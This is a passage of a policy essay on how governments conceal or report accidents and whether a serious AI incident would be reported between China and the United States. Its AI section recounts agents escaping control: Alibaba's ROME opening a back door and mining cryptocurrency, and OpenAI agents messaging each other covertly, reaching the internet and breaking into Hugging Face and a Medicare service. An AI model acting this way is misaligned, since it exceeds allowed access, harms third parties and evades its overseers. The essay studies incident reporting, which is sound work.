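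Beijing then withheld information itself. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. A team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the genome anyway on 11 January, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". On 14 January the head of the commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press. The public heard only on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

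China reported COVID-19 much faster than SARS. The genome was public within two weeks of the first announcement, and scientists in Berlin had a test within days of that. But a six-day delay matters a great deal when infections are doubling every few days.

### A radioactive cloud, 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. The amounts were harmless. The stations detected no other reactor products with it, so a damaged reactor was an unlikely source. On 9 November, France's nuclear safety institute calculated from the winds that it had probably come from somewhere between the Volga and the Ural Mountains.

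Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident at its plants. Later in November, Russia's own weather service published measurements from villages near Mayak, a nuclear reprocessing plant in the Urals. At one village, contamination had been 986 times the previous month's level. A Russian commission suggested that a falling satellite might be the source, although the IAEA had found no fallen satellite that contained ruthenium. Olivier Masson, Georg Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) combined more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that Mayak was the likely source.

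Russia has never acknowledged an accident, and it may not have broken the convention, which covers only releases that matter for safety in another country. It is also unclear whether Moscow was lying or managers at Mayak had told it nothing.

### How Chinese flying became safer

Chinese airlines were arguably the most dangerous in the world for much of the 1990s, as Pasztor (2007) recounts in *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record*. By 2007 China was among the safest countries to fly in. After a fatal crash in 2010, its airlines went more than eleven years without another.

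Foreign regulators played a large part in this improvement. *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (Kraus 2010) describes agreements between the Chinese and American aviation authorities from 1986 on. China stopped running its airlines through the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) and turned it into a regulator modelled on the American one. The Americans trained its staff, opened an office in Beijing and took part in a safety review of the whole system. The review's 1997 report found that the CAAC met international standards but would need more resources as air traffic grew. Kraus is the American agency's historian and has some reason to emphasise its help, and China was also buying many new aircraft. But airliner crashes are hard to hide, so the improvement itself is almost certainly real.

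In 1997 the CAAC also ordered airlines to fit devices that record how pilots fly on every trip. Managers used the data to punish pilots, even for small mistakes. *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) explains that pilots at Shanghai Airlines responded by saying as little as possible in interviews with investigators. Captains stopped letting first officers fly, because they would share the punishment for a first officer's mistake.

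In 2005 the airline began testing a gentler policy. Pilots who reported a minor mistake within 48 hours were not punished if the recorder confirmed their account and they had done nothing similar in the past year. The airline received 4 reports from crews in 2004, 262 in 2005 and 716 in 2007, although the rate of actual mistakes did not rise. Some middle managers objected because they could no longer find out whom to blame.

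These are one airline's own figures, and many of the reports turned out to concern nothing serious. But the figures suggest that a high chance of being caught isn't enough to make people admit mistakes. The recorders had already made mistakes hard to hide, but pilots became forthcoming only when the penalty for admitting them fell.

### The China Eastern crash

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Censors removed reports and discussion of the crash. That May, the state newspaper Global Times reported that the foreign ministry had said China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, would release information "promptly and accurately".

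International rules call for a final report as soon as possible, and a yearly statement if the report takes more than 12 months. In its last statement, in 2024, the CAAC said it had found nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather. In 2025 it refused a request for more information, warning that disclosure could "endanger national security and social stability", according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a final report.

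Outsiders know more because Boeing is an American company, which gave the US National Transportation Safety Board a role in the inquiry. The board read the flight data recorder in its Washington laboratory. Under American law, it must release its records on a foreign crash after two years, even if the country leading the inquiry has not finished it. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA* shows that an American investigator warned the CAAC about this by email in March 2024 and said she would prefer the CAAC to release the data in its own report.

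In spring 2026 the board released the data in response to a freedom of information request. Both engines' fuel switches had moved to cutoff at cruising altitude, and nobody had switched them back on. Experts interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) thought somebody in the cockpit had caused the dive deliberately. Movements of the control wheels also suggested a struggle, though one expert did not consider that evidence conclusive. The cockpit voice recordings might settle the matter, but the Americans sent them to China and kept no copy, according to Regan's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*.

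The CAAC has the data from both recorders, so a lack of information can't explain this silence. It learned to handle pilots' small mistakes openly, but it has kept quiet about what may have been a mass murder by an employee of a state-owned airline.

India, whose status as a democracy is disputed, offers a comparison. An Air India jet crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, also after its fuel switches moved to cutoff. Indian investigators disclosed the switch movement in a preliminary report a month later. CNA's *Air India crash report delayed due to unfinished engine examination* (2026) reports that they then missed the one-year target for a final report because engine examinations in the United States were unfinished. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reports that a minister had to answer questions about the crash in parliament and promised to publish the findings.

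### What Britain and Japan concealed

In autumn 1957, two plants that made plutonium for nuclear weapons had serious accidents eleven days apart. On 29 September, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak in the Soviet Union. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years and told them little about why. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev revealed the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the Soviet government acknowledged it in 1989.

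Britain, a democracy, kept its nuclear programme under similar military secrecy. When a reactor caught fire at Windscale in northern England on 10 October 1957, the public heard about it within days, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from surrounding farms. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full report of the official inquiry because he feared its criticisms would discourage the Americans from sharing nuclear secrets. The report was not released until 1988.

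Democracies have also had near misses that nobody reported. In June 1999, three control rods slipped out of position during an inspection at the Shika nuclear plant in Japan, starting a 15-minute chain reaction in a reactor that was supposed to be shut down. Managers kept the event out of the records, and the company admitted it in 2007, after the government had ordered electricity companies to search their past for misconduct. The search also led another company to disclose a similar 1978 event at Fukushima. Neither event had become public before then, despite Japan's free press and elections.

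### What brought the facts out

| Accident | How outsiders learned of it | When the authorities or company admitted the main facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | An exiled scientist | After 32 years |
| Windscale, 1957 | Official announcement | Within days (the fire); after 30 years (the full inquiry) |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Émigré press | After 13 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Swedish monitors | After 3 days (the explosion); after more than a year (the control rods) |
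| Shika, 1999 | A search ordered by the government | After 8 years |
| SARS, 2002 | Messages abroad, then a surgeon's letter | After 5 months |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Leaked notices | After about 3 weeks from the first announcement |
| Ruthenium, 2017 | European monitors | Never |
| China Eastern, 2022 | Visible at once | Not yet (the cause) |

Local officials were often the first to hide something, as at Chernobyl and in Wuhan. The central government then learned the truth and usually hid part of it for longer. So a central government's false statement in the first few days may well be sincere, but one it still repeats a year later seldom is. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the army kept the secret from the start, and local doctors were among the people it deceived.

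Military secrecy is associated with the longest delays in reporting accidents, in Britain as well as the Soviet Union. It also made Beijing's count of SARS cases less reliable, although the disease had nothing to do with weapons.

Fear of losing trade and travel gives officials another reason to delay reporting, and foreign governments can add to that fear by restricting travel from countries that report promptly. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Within about two days, Britain, the United States and the European Union had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa.

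Outside detection worked fastest when something physical crossed a border and frightened people. Even then, it mostly forced governments to admit that an accident had happened, and European monitors could not make Russia admit anything about ruthenium. Swedish monitors could not have found the fault in Chernobyl's control rods. Explanations came from records and from insiders, such as the Sverdlovsk pathologists, the surgeon in Beijing and the engineers on the Soviet commissions.

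### The accidents nobody knows about

Every concealed accident described here eventually came to light, at least in part. Accidents that officials hid successfully can't appear on any such list, so the known cases make concealment look less successful than it is.

The known cases also make outside detection look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 serious accidents happen and officials try to hide them all. Outsiders discover 36 of the 40 that leave traces abroad, but only 6 of the 60 that don't. A historian who studied those 42 known accidents would conclude that foreign monitors expose most accidents, when 58 of the 100 are still secret.

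Famous cases are biased against nondemocratic states in one respect, because people easily forget honest reports. In March 2013, China told the WHO about a new bird flu, H7N9, after confirming only three cases, and shared the genetic sequences at once. Few people outside public health remember this report. Comparisons of known cover-ups may also make democracies look worse than they are, because cover-ups there are more likely to be exposed by journalists, courts and archives.

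Much of what is known about Soviet accidents came out only because the Soviet Union opened up and then collapsed. The Chinese Communist Party's archives remain closed. Foreign governments don't always publish what they find. The CIA knew about the explosion at Mayak long before Medvedev wrote about it but did not disclose it, perhaps because the news would have made Americans worry about their own nuclear plants.

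## Would a serious AI incident be reported?

While the Chinese company Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME, the agent opened a back door to an outside computer and began using Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that neither action was part of its task. Alibaba's researchers revealed the episode themselves in a technical paper in December 2025. They wrote that a firewall had flagged strange traffic, which they took for an ordinary security problem until they compared the alarms with the training records.

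So Chinese AI companies sometimes admit to accidents. But ROME did little damage, and the story made its developers look alert and the agent look capable. A harder test would be whether a company would report an agent that copied itself onto servers outside the company's control a week before a major launch.

### From the company to the regulator

Somebody at the company would first have to recognise the incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper on Chinese emergency planning, suggests that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous capabilities and which results would count as a warning. For now, Chinese companies have only advisory guidelines on AI emergencies, which the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and harmful content, according to MLex's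 *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

The legal duty to report comes from general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. They apply to "network operators", a term broad enough to include any AI company with an online service. An incident is an event that damages a network or its data and harms the country, society or the economy. An ordinary company must report a serious incident to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within four hours of discovering it. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, and central government bodies have two.

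How serious an incident is depends mostly on the damage. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the lawyer Samuel Yang (2025), sets out the thresholds. The table lists those most relevant to an AI company, and meeting any one of them is enough.

| Level | Direct losses (yuan) | People whose personal data leaked | People who lost transport, utilities or similar services |
|---|---|---|---|
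| Significant | Over 5 million | Over 1 million | Over 100,000 |
| Major | Over 20 million | Over 10 million | Over 1 million |
| Particularly major | Over 100 million | 100 million or more | Over 10 million |

The provincial office has one hour to report incidents at the two higher levels to the CAC's headquarters, according to the CAC's published answers to journalists. Headquarters should therefore learn of a major incident within five hours of its discovery. The answers give no such deadline for passing on an incident that is only "significant".

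An escaped agent might not meet even the lowest reporting threshold. If it had copied itself but damaged nothing, the company could truthfully say it had no losses. By contrast, illegal content on the home page of a prefecture government's website qualifies once it has been up for 30 minutes. Lawyers disagree about whether to report incidents below the thresholds. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, finds no duty to report them, while Yang suggests that cautious companies do so until the CAC clarifies the matter.

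The rules also appear to cover only incidents inside China, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. If the agent damaged an American hospital's network but left Chinese systems unharmed, its developer might have no duty under these rules to tell Beijing, even though this is the kind of incident Washington would most want to hear about.

### What a company risks by keeping quiet

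Under China's revised Cybersecurity Law, fines for the most serious violations can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for an individual. If personal data are involved, a separate law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Ten million yuan is a small sum for a large AI company, though the fine on individuals might worry its managers more.

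The reporting rules punish a late, false or missing report more heavily when it leads to serious harm. A company that hides an escape therefore risks much less if the escape causes no damage. Officials and managers already have the strongest incentive to hide such near misses.

The rules reward some honesty. A company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. This resembles the policy that made pilots at Shanghai Airlines more forthcoming, except that the Chinese regulator decides afterward whether to be lenient. Officials can also be punished for failing to pass reports on.

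Anyone can report an incident through a national hotline, a website or the messaging app WeChat, so an engineer could bypass a reluctant manager. But the official form, which Yang translates, requires the reporter's name and mobile number. China Law Library's English translation of the rules, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, contains no protection for employees who report their employer.

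The CAC and the police may need help understanding the report they receive. The rules do not list an AI testing body such as Shanghai AI Laboratory among the recipients, though the CAC could ask one for advice. The rules also do not mention foreign governments, and it is unclear who in Beijing would decide to warn another country. Incidents involving state secrets go through separate procedures.

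### What happened to reports of software flaws

China has more experience with reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that hackers can use to break into a system. These reports are a close precedent for AI incident reports because outsiders can't easily see an unreported flaw, and because the recipient of a warning can also learn from it how to attack.

Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rule also restricts publishing flaws before a fix is available and forbids anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. In a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso (2023) found that the industry ministry shares the information with China's national emergency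 response team for computer networks, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security.

This shows that Chinese intelligence can get early access to the reports, though not that it has used any particular flaw. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and it thought the new rule was a likely reason. More skilled hackers could also explain the increase.

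China's industry ministry punished Alibaba for reporting a software flaw to foreigners first. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program on which much of the internet relied, and told the American foundation that maintains it, which needed to know so that it could write a fix. The ministry heard about the flaw about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months, according to Chinese press reports. An engineer who remembers this case may hesitate to tell an American laboratory about a dangerous AI agent.

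There is also evidence that officials altered records. The Ministry of State Security runs an older public database of software flaws. In 2017 the American security firm Recorded Future found that this database usually listed flaws faster than its American counterpart, taking an average of 13 days compared with 33. But it was much slower to list some of the most dangerous flaws, and hackers linked to China used a few of those in the meantime. Recorded Future suspected that the ministry was delaying these listings while it considered how to use the flaws.

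When Recorded Future checked again a few months later, somebody had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 of the slow entries, so that the delays disappeared. The firm has received money from the CIA's investment arm, which is a reason for some caution. But it had kept the earlier data, so the evidence that the dates were changed is strong, though the motive is less certain.

In this field, then, the Chinese government seems to fail mainly by withholding information rather than lacking it. It could withhold information about AI incidents too. A report under the 2025 rules must describe the attacker's route and the flaws it used, so if an AI agent escaped by discovering a new flaw, the report would give the security services a flaw they might prefer to keep secret.

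American agencies do this too. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft about it only in 2017, after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Hackers soon used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but generally does not require companies to report their unpublished flaws to the government first.

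### What the US-China channel leaves open

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 might give Chinese officials a lawful way to warn Washington. In the passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes from the two governments, each creates the channel in one sentence and neither defines an incident. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has since said that each side should be able to warn the other quickly and directly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the November meeting in Shenzhen, mentions communication about AI risks and human control, but not the channel.

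Neither the United States nor China has announced who will staff the AI alert system. Previous lines between the two countries have failed because nobody answered. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The people on duty for AI incidents would need enough technical knowledge to understand a message and enough authority to wake a minister.

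Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the United States and China can do this without trusting each other, because both are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted whether the two countries would use the system effectively. Lim and Kok point out that the system gives companies no role. Before the September talks, American officials reportedly planned to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

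The definition of an incident is also undecided. The original American proposal covered incidents serious enough to be national security events, which would exclude ROME and most other near misses. In 1971, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Because they defined the duty by the kind of event, it applied even if no damage had occurred. An AI agreement could similarly require notification whenever an agent copies itself outside its developer's control or breaks into somebody else's network.

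The governments would also have to agree on what happens after an alert. Suppose Beijing warns Washington that a runaway Chinese agent is attacking American banks. The Americans would want to know how to recognise and stop it, and might ask for a copy of the model. They might also want to disable the Chinese servers it runs on, and Beijing could regard that as an attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that such misunderstandings are possible until the two sides agree on how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

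### How long OpenAI's incidents took to come out

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 are American. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity test, and its staff had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the preceding months from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August.

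| What OpenAI's agents did | When | Public by | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began leaving each other messages in an internal software store | Mid-May | 5 August | About 12 weeks |
| Reached the internet through that store | 26 May | 5 August | 10 weeks |
| Overloaded the store and caused an outage | 4 July | 5 August | 1 month |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July | 22 July | 3 weeks |
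| Entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service | June | 17 November | 5½ months |

These incidents became public no later than the dates given, so some of the delays may have been shorter. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agents saw individual patients' records in Australia.

For some of this time, OpenAI itself did not know that its agents were the attackers. It realised this when, after investigating, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that they had already been cancelled because somebody had used them in an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

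The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim who could speak publicly, and it became public within three weeks. The earlier incidents inside OpenAI took longer to become public, and might have stayed secret if they had not led to the break-in. This fits the prediction that near misses are the least likely incidents to be disclosed. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report that described the company's own mistakes. No Chinese company is known to have published a comparable report, but no Chinese incident of that size is known either.

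American law might not have required OpenAI to report. California requires the largest developers to tell a state office about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But losing control of a model counts under that law only if it causes death or injury. China's four-hour deadline is much shorter, but its reporting thresholds also depend mainly on harm that has already happened.

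### What silence means

Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 20% chance that another country has had a serious AI incident in the past year. The country detects 70% of such incidents and reports 30% of those it detects, and it never raises false alarms. It would then report only 21% of its incidents (0.7 × 0.3) and say nothing about the other 79%. If the year passes without a report, the chance that there was an incident is

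(0.2 × 0.79) / (0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8) ≈ 16%.

The silence has barely changed the foreign government's estimate. Silence would be more informative from a country that is better at detecting incidents and more willing to report them.

| Incidents detected | Detected incidents reported | Chance of an incident, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 16% |
| 90% | 30% | 15% |
| 70% | 90% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | Under 5% |

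In the second row, the country has bought better monitoring equipment but is as secretive as before, so foreigners gain almost nothing. Greater openness helps much more in this example because secrecy is the bigger problem. Technical help would be more useful for a country that reports 90% of what it detects but detects only 30%.

Long periods without an alert can be misleading too. If each year is independent of the others, there is a 59% chance that the country in the first row had at least one serious incident during five years without an alert. A diplomat who cites those five years as evidence of safety would probably be wrong. For the country in the last row, the chance of at least one serious incident is 21%.

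These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for China or the United States. A foreign government could still use the method to compare its own guesses. It should raise its estimate of the probability that an incident happened if it has other evidence, such as unexplained traffic from a laboratory's servers.

### Why an admission is stronger evidence

A country's statement that it has had no AI incidents is weak evidence, because a country hiding one would usually say the same. An admission is more credible, since few governments would invent an embarrassing failure. Courts make a similar assumption when they give extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest.

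Even if the country in the first row also reported a false incident in 1% of the years when nothing happened, an admission would raise the chance of a real incident from 20% to 84%. That is much higher than the chance after a denial.

An admission can still mislead, because a developer might exaggerate an incident to advertise its model's capabilities, or a government might admit to a small failure to distract attention from a larger one. The Soviet delegation that explained Chernobyl in 1986 was candid about much of the accident but did not mention the control rods. An admission is therefore good evidence that an incident happened, but weaker evidence that everything has been disclosed.

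More reports can also be a sign of improvement. In 2001 Denmark began guaranteeing confidentiality and immunity to air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, surely in large part because controllers were more willing to report. Allen Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals with higher rates of incident reports tended to have better safety cultures, and found no link between those rates and death rates.

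If China sent five alerts in the channel's first year and the United States sent none, that would not show that Chinese AI was more dangerous, because China might be reporting more honestly. To tell whether a rise in reports comes from more honest reporting or worsening safety, analysts could look at incidents that are hard to hide, such as attacks on foreign networks. If these stay rare while reports of minor failures increase, reporting has probably improved.

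### How to get more honest reports

American aviation has the longest-running program for protecting people who report mistakes. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about the incident. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

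The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which could not punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. Its staff remove names from the reports, and the regulator normally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

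An AI agreement could separate the body that collects incident reports from the body that punishes. Chinese engineers might tell a technical institute about a strange result more readily than they would tell the Cyberspace Administration of China or the police. American engineers might also prefer to report to a technical body, because they might fear a prosecutor or their company's lawyers.

Governments also need protection from being punished for reporting. When South Africa honestly reported the Omicron variant, other countries quickly imposed travel bans on it. If a Chinese report led directly to tighter chip controls, Beijing would regret sending it. The United States and China could agree that a prompt report of an accident would not trigger sanctions by itself, while a deliberate attack or a cover-up still could. American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks, as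 Stanciuc reports, so they have given no such assurance, and Congress could ignore one if they did.

Both governments have more reason to send reports if they receive them in return. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an association whose members share reports of accidents and near misses in confidence. An operator that contributes gets warnings about faults that its own reactors may have. OpenAI's technical report has already warned Chinese developers about agents that use a software store to communicate, and American officials could reasonably ask for something similar in return. But a government that suspects the other of hiding incidents may stop reporting its own.

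Regular reporting would make it harder for a government to excuse its silence about an incident. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send each other test messages every hour, so they quickly notice if it stops working. AI officials could similarly exchange monthly statements that either describe an incident or declare that there were none. A government could still lie, but it would have to do so in writing, and being found out later would damage its credibility more than failing to report the incident.

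None of this will help much if the engineer who sees the problem is afraid to report it. California's AI law protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. China already pays informants who expose hidden workplace accidents, and could do the same for those who expose hidden incidents at AI laboratories. As a first step, it could make the name and telephone number on the CAC's form optional.

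## Do nondemocratic governments keep technical promises?

An AI agreement would require governments to report incidents, restrict what their own laboratories and armies do, and keep to those restrictions when they became inconvenient. Many political scientists expected democracies to be better at this. Later research has weakened that expectation without overturning it.

### What a broken promise costs a leader

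The main theory began as an explanation of threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), by the political scientist James Fearon, models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, known as audience costs, and the damage grows as the public confrontation goes on. A threat is therefore more believable if the leader who makes it would suffer for not carrying it out.

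A leader tempted to break a promise secretly weighs the chance of discovery and the penalty, much as an official does when tempted to hide bad news. For the leader, the penalty is audience costs. Democracies seemed to have the advantage on both counts, because a free press makes discovery more likely and voters can remove the leader. Legislatures and courts also make it harder to reverse a commitment once it has become law.

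In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that this view underestimated how vulnerable many dictators are. Soviet party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, and nearly all the other top officials kept their jobs. Weeks thought an autocrat would face audience costs if insiders could plot without the leader's secret police finding out, if they disapproved of backing down, and if foreigners could see that the leader was at risk. She tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by estimating how often countries that were threatened or attacked responded with military action.

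| Government that started the dispute | Estimated chance that the target resisted |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family shares power | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Foreigners seem to have taken single-party regimes as seriously as democracies, and personalist regimes much less seriously. This suggests that Putin's Russia is less credible than a democracy or a single-party regime. China and Saudi Arabia are harder to classify because both have moved toward personal rule. In 2017, for example, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained several of his own relatives.

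These figures concern threats and measure audience costs only indirectly. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard later searched crises since 1945 for signs of audience costs and found hardly any. Domestic audiences cared more about whether a policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent. A secret violation of an AI agreement poses a further difficulty, because if the Politburo had ordered it, the people best placed to punish Xi would already know about it and would probably have agreed to it.

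### Which governments cooperate

Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) extended the argument from threats to cooperation. They found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist ones. They argued that this was because single-party leaders have to answer to somebody, can't change policy as suddenly and are somewhat more open.

Since 2000, democracies have generally not belonged to more international organisations than nondemocracies, according to *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025). Over the paper's whole period, 1816 to 2023, democracies did belong to more, but the difference came from the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, when many countries were becoming democratic.

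Results differ by measure. Bochtler (2021), in *Authoritarian Member States of the UN*, examined almost 15,000 draft resolutions and found that autocracies co-sponsored fewer of them overall but preferred one another as partners. Formal records may also understate cooperation in the Gulf. According to IFES, an American organisation that supports elections abroad, the Middle East's absolute monarchies sign few treaties with each other and cooperate informally instead.

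A country can join an organisation and ignore its rules, so studies of behaviour are more useful. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018), in *Cooperative Autocracies*, looked at treaties that protect foreign investors from having their property seized. By 2010 the average autocracy had faced less than one claim under such treaties, and the average democracy almost three. Qatar and Belarus had faced none, while Canada had faced 15. Claim counts are an imperfect measure of compliance, however, because many of the claims were frivolous and a company with a factory in Belarus may be reluctant to sue.

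Arias and colleagues argue that autocrats comply with investment treaties because they gain more from them. Suppose investors see a 10% risk of seizure in a democracy and a 40% risk in an autocracy. A treaty that halves both risks lowers the first by 5 percentage points and the second by 20. The treaty gives the autocracy credibility that its own courts could not. By the same logic, a country that wants to sell its AI models abroad would gain the most from outside inspection if foreigners distrust its own safety tests. But investment treaties let a company take a government to an international tribunal, and no AI agreement does.

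Trade ties may restrain autocracies too. Mazumder (2017) argues in *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation* that autocracies at the centre of the network of trade agreements are less likely to start military disputes.

Studies of military alliances disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely to break alliance commitments in wartime, but Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) found that countries were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader with different supporters took power, though less so in democracies.

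An autocrat who wants a deal can also reach one more easily than an elected leader can. Goldfien (2025) points out in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that Gorbachev and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat favoured compromise and could pursue it without worrying about voters. Their democratic partners, Ronald Reagan and Menachem Begin, needed reputations as hardliners to convince the public that a deal was wise. Xi would not need 67 senators to approve a treaty, as an American president would. But Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, so nobody knows who would inherit his promises.

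### A weapons programme behind a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and signed it in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that greatly expanded Soviet research on biological weapons. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

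Soviet leaders had ordered this violation, so better control over laboratories would not have prevented it. Many of the diplomats who defended the country's record abroad apparently knew nothing about the programme and could deny it sincerely.

The chance of being caught was low. The convention does not provide for inspections, and a country that suspected a violation could take its complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites could not reliably tell a vaccine factory from a weapons factory. The anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk raised suspicions but did not reveal how large the programme was. Western governments learned its size mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989.

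The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and its own breach was tiny by comparison. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that President Richard Nixon had ordered it to destroy. But the United States has also helped keep the convention hard to enforce by rejecting a draft agreement in 2001 that would have added inspections.

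### A banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that destroys the ozone layer and was once common in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and China reported that it had stopped in 2007. An international fund paid China about $150 million to close its CFC production.

The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that worldwide emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, which was hard to explain unless somebody was making the gas again.

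Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the global increase in emissions to China, using air monitors on islands in South Korea and Japan and wind data to work out where the emissions came from. Yearly emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable monitors nearby.

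The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies, but the illegal production it reported finding was far too small to account for the emissions.

Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) estimated that eastern China's emissions then fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly 10,000 tonnes below the annual level in 2014–2017. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 alone. Foreign scientists may not deserve all the credit, because emissions of two related gases had begun to fall a year or two earlier. This suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, when Beijing was also cracking down on other kinds of pollution.

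There is no good evidence that Beijing ordered or approved the violation. It had little to gain from slightly cheaper foam, and it acted once the problem was public. It probably gave other countries false assurances for several years because it did not know what its own factories were doing. The monitors therefore helped the Chinese government as well as its treaty partners.

### The promise not to steal trade secrets

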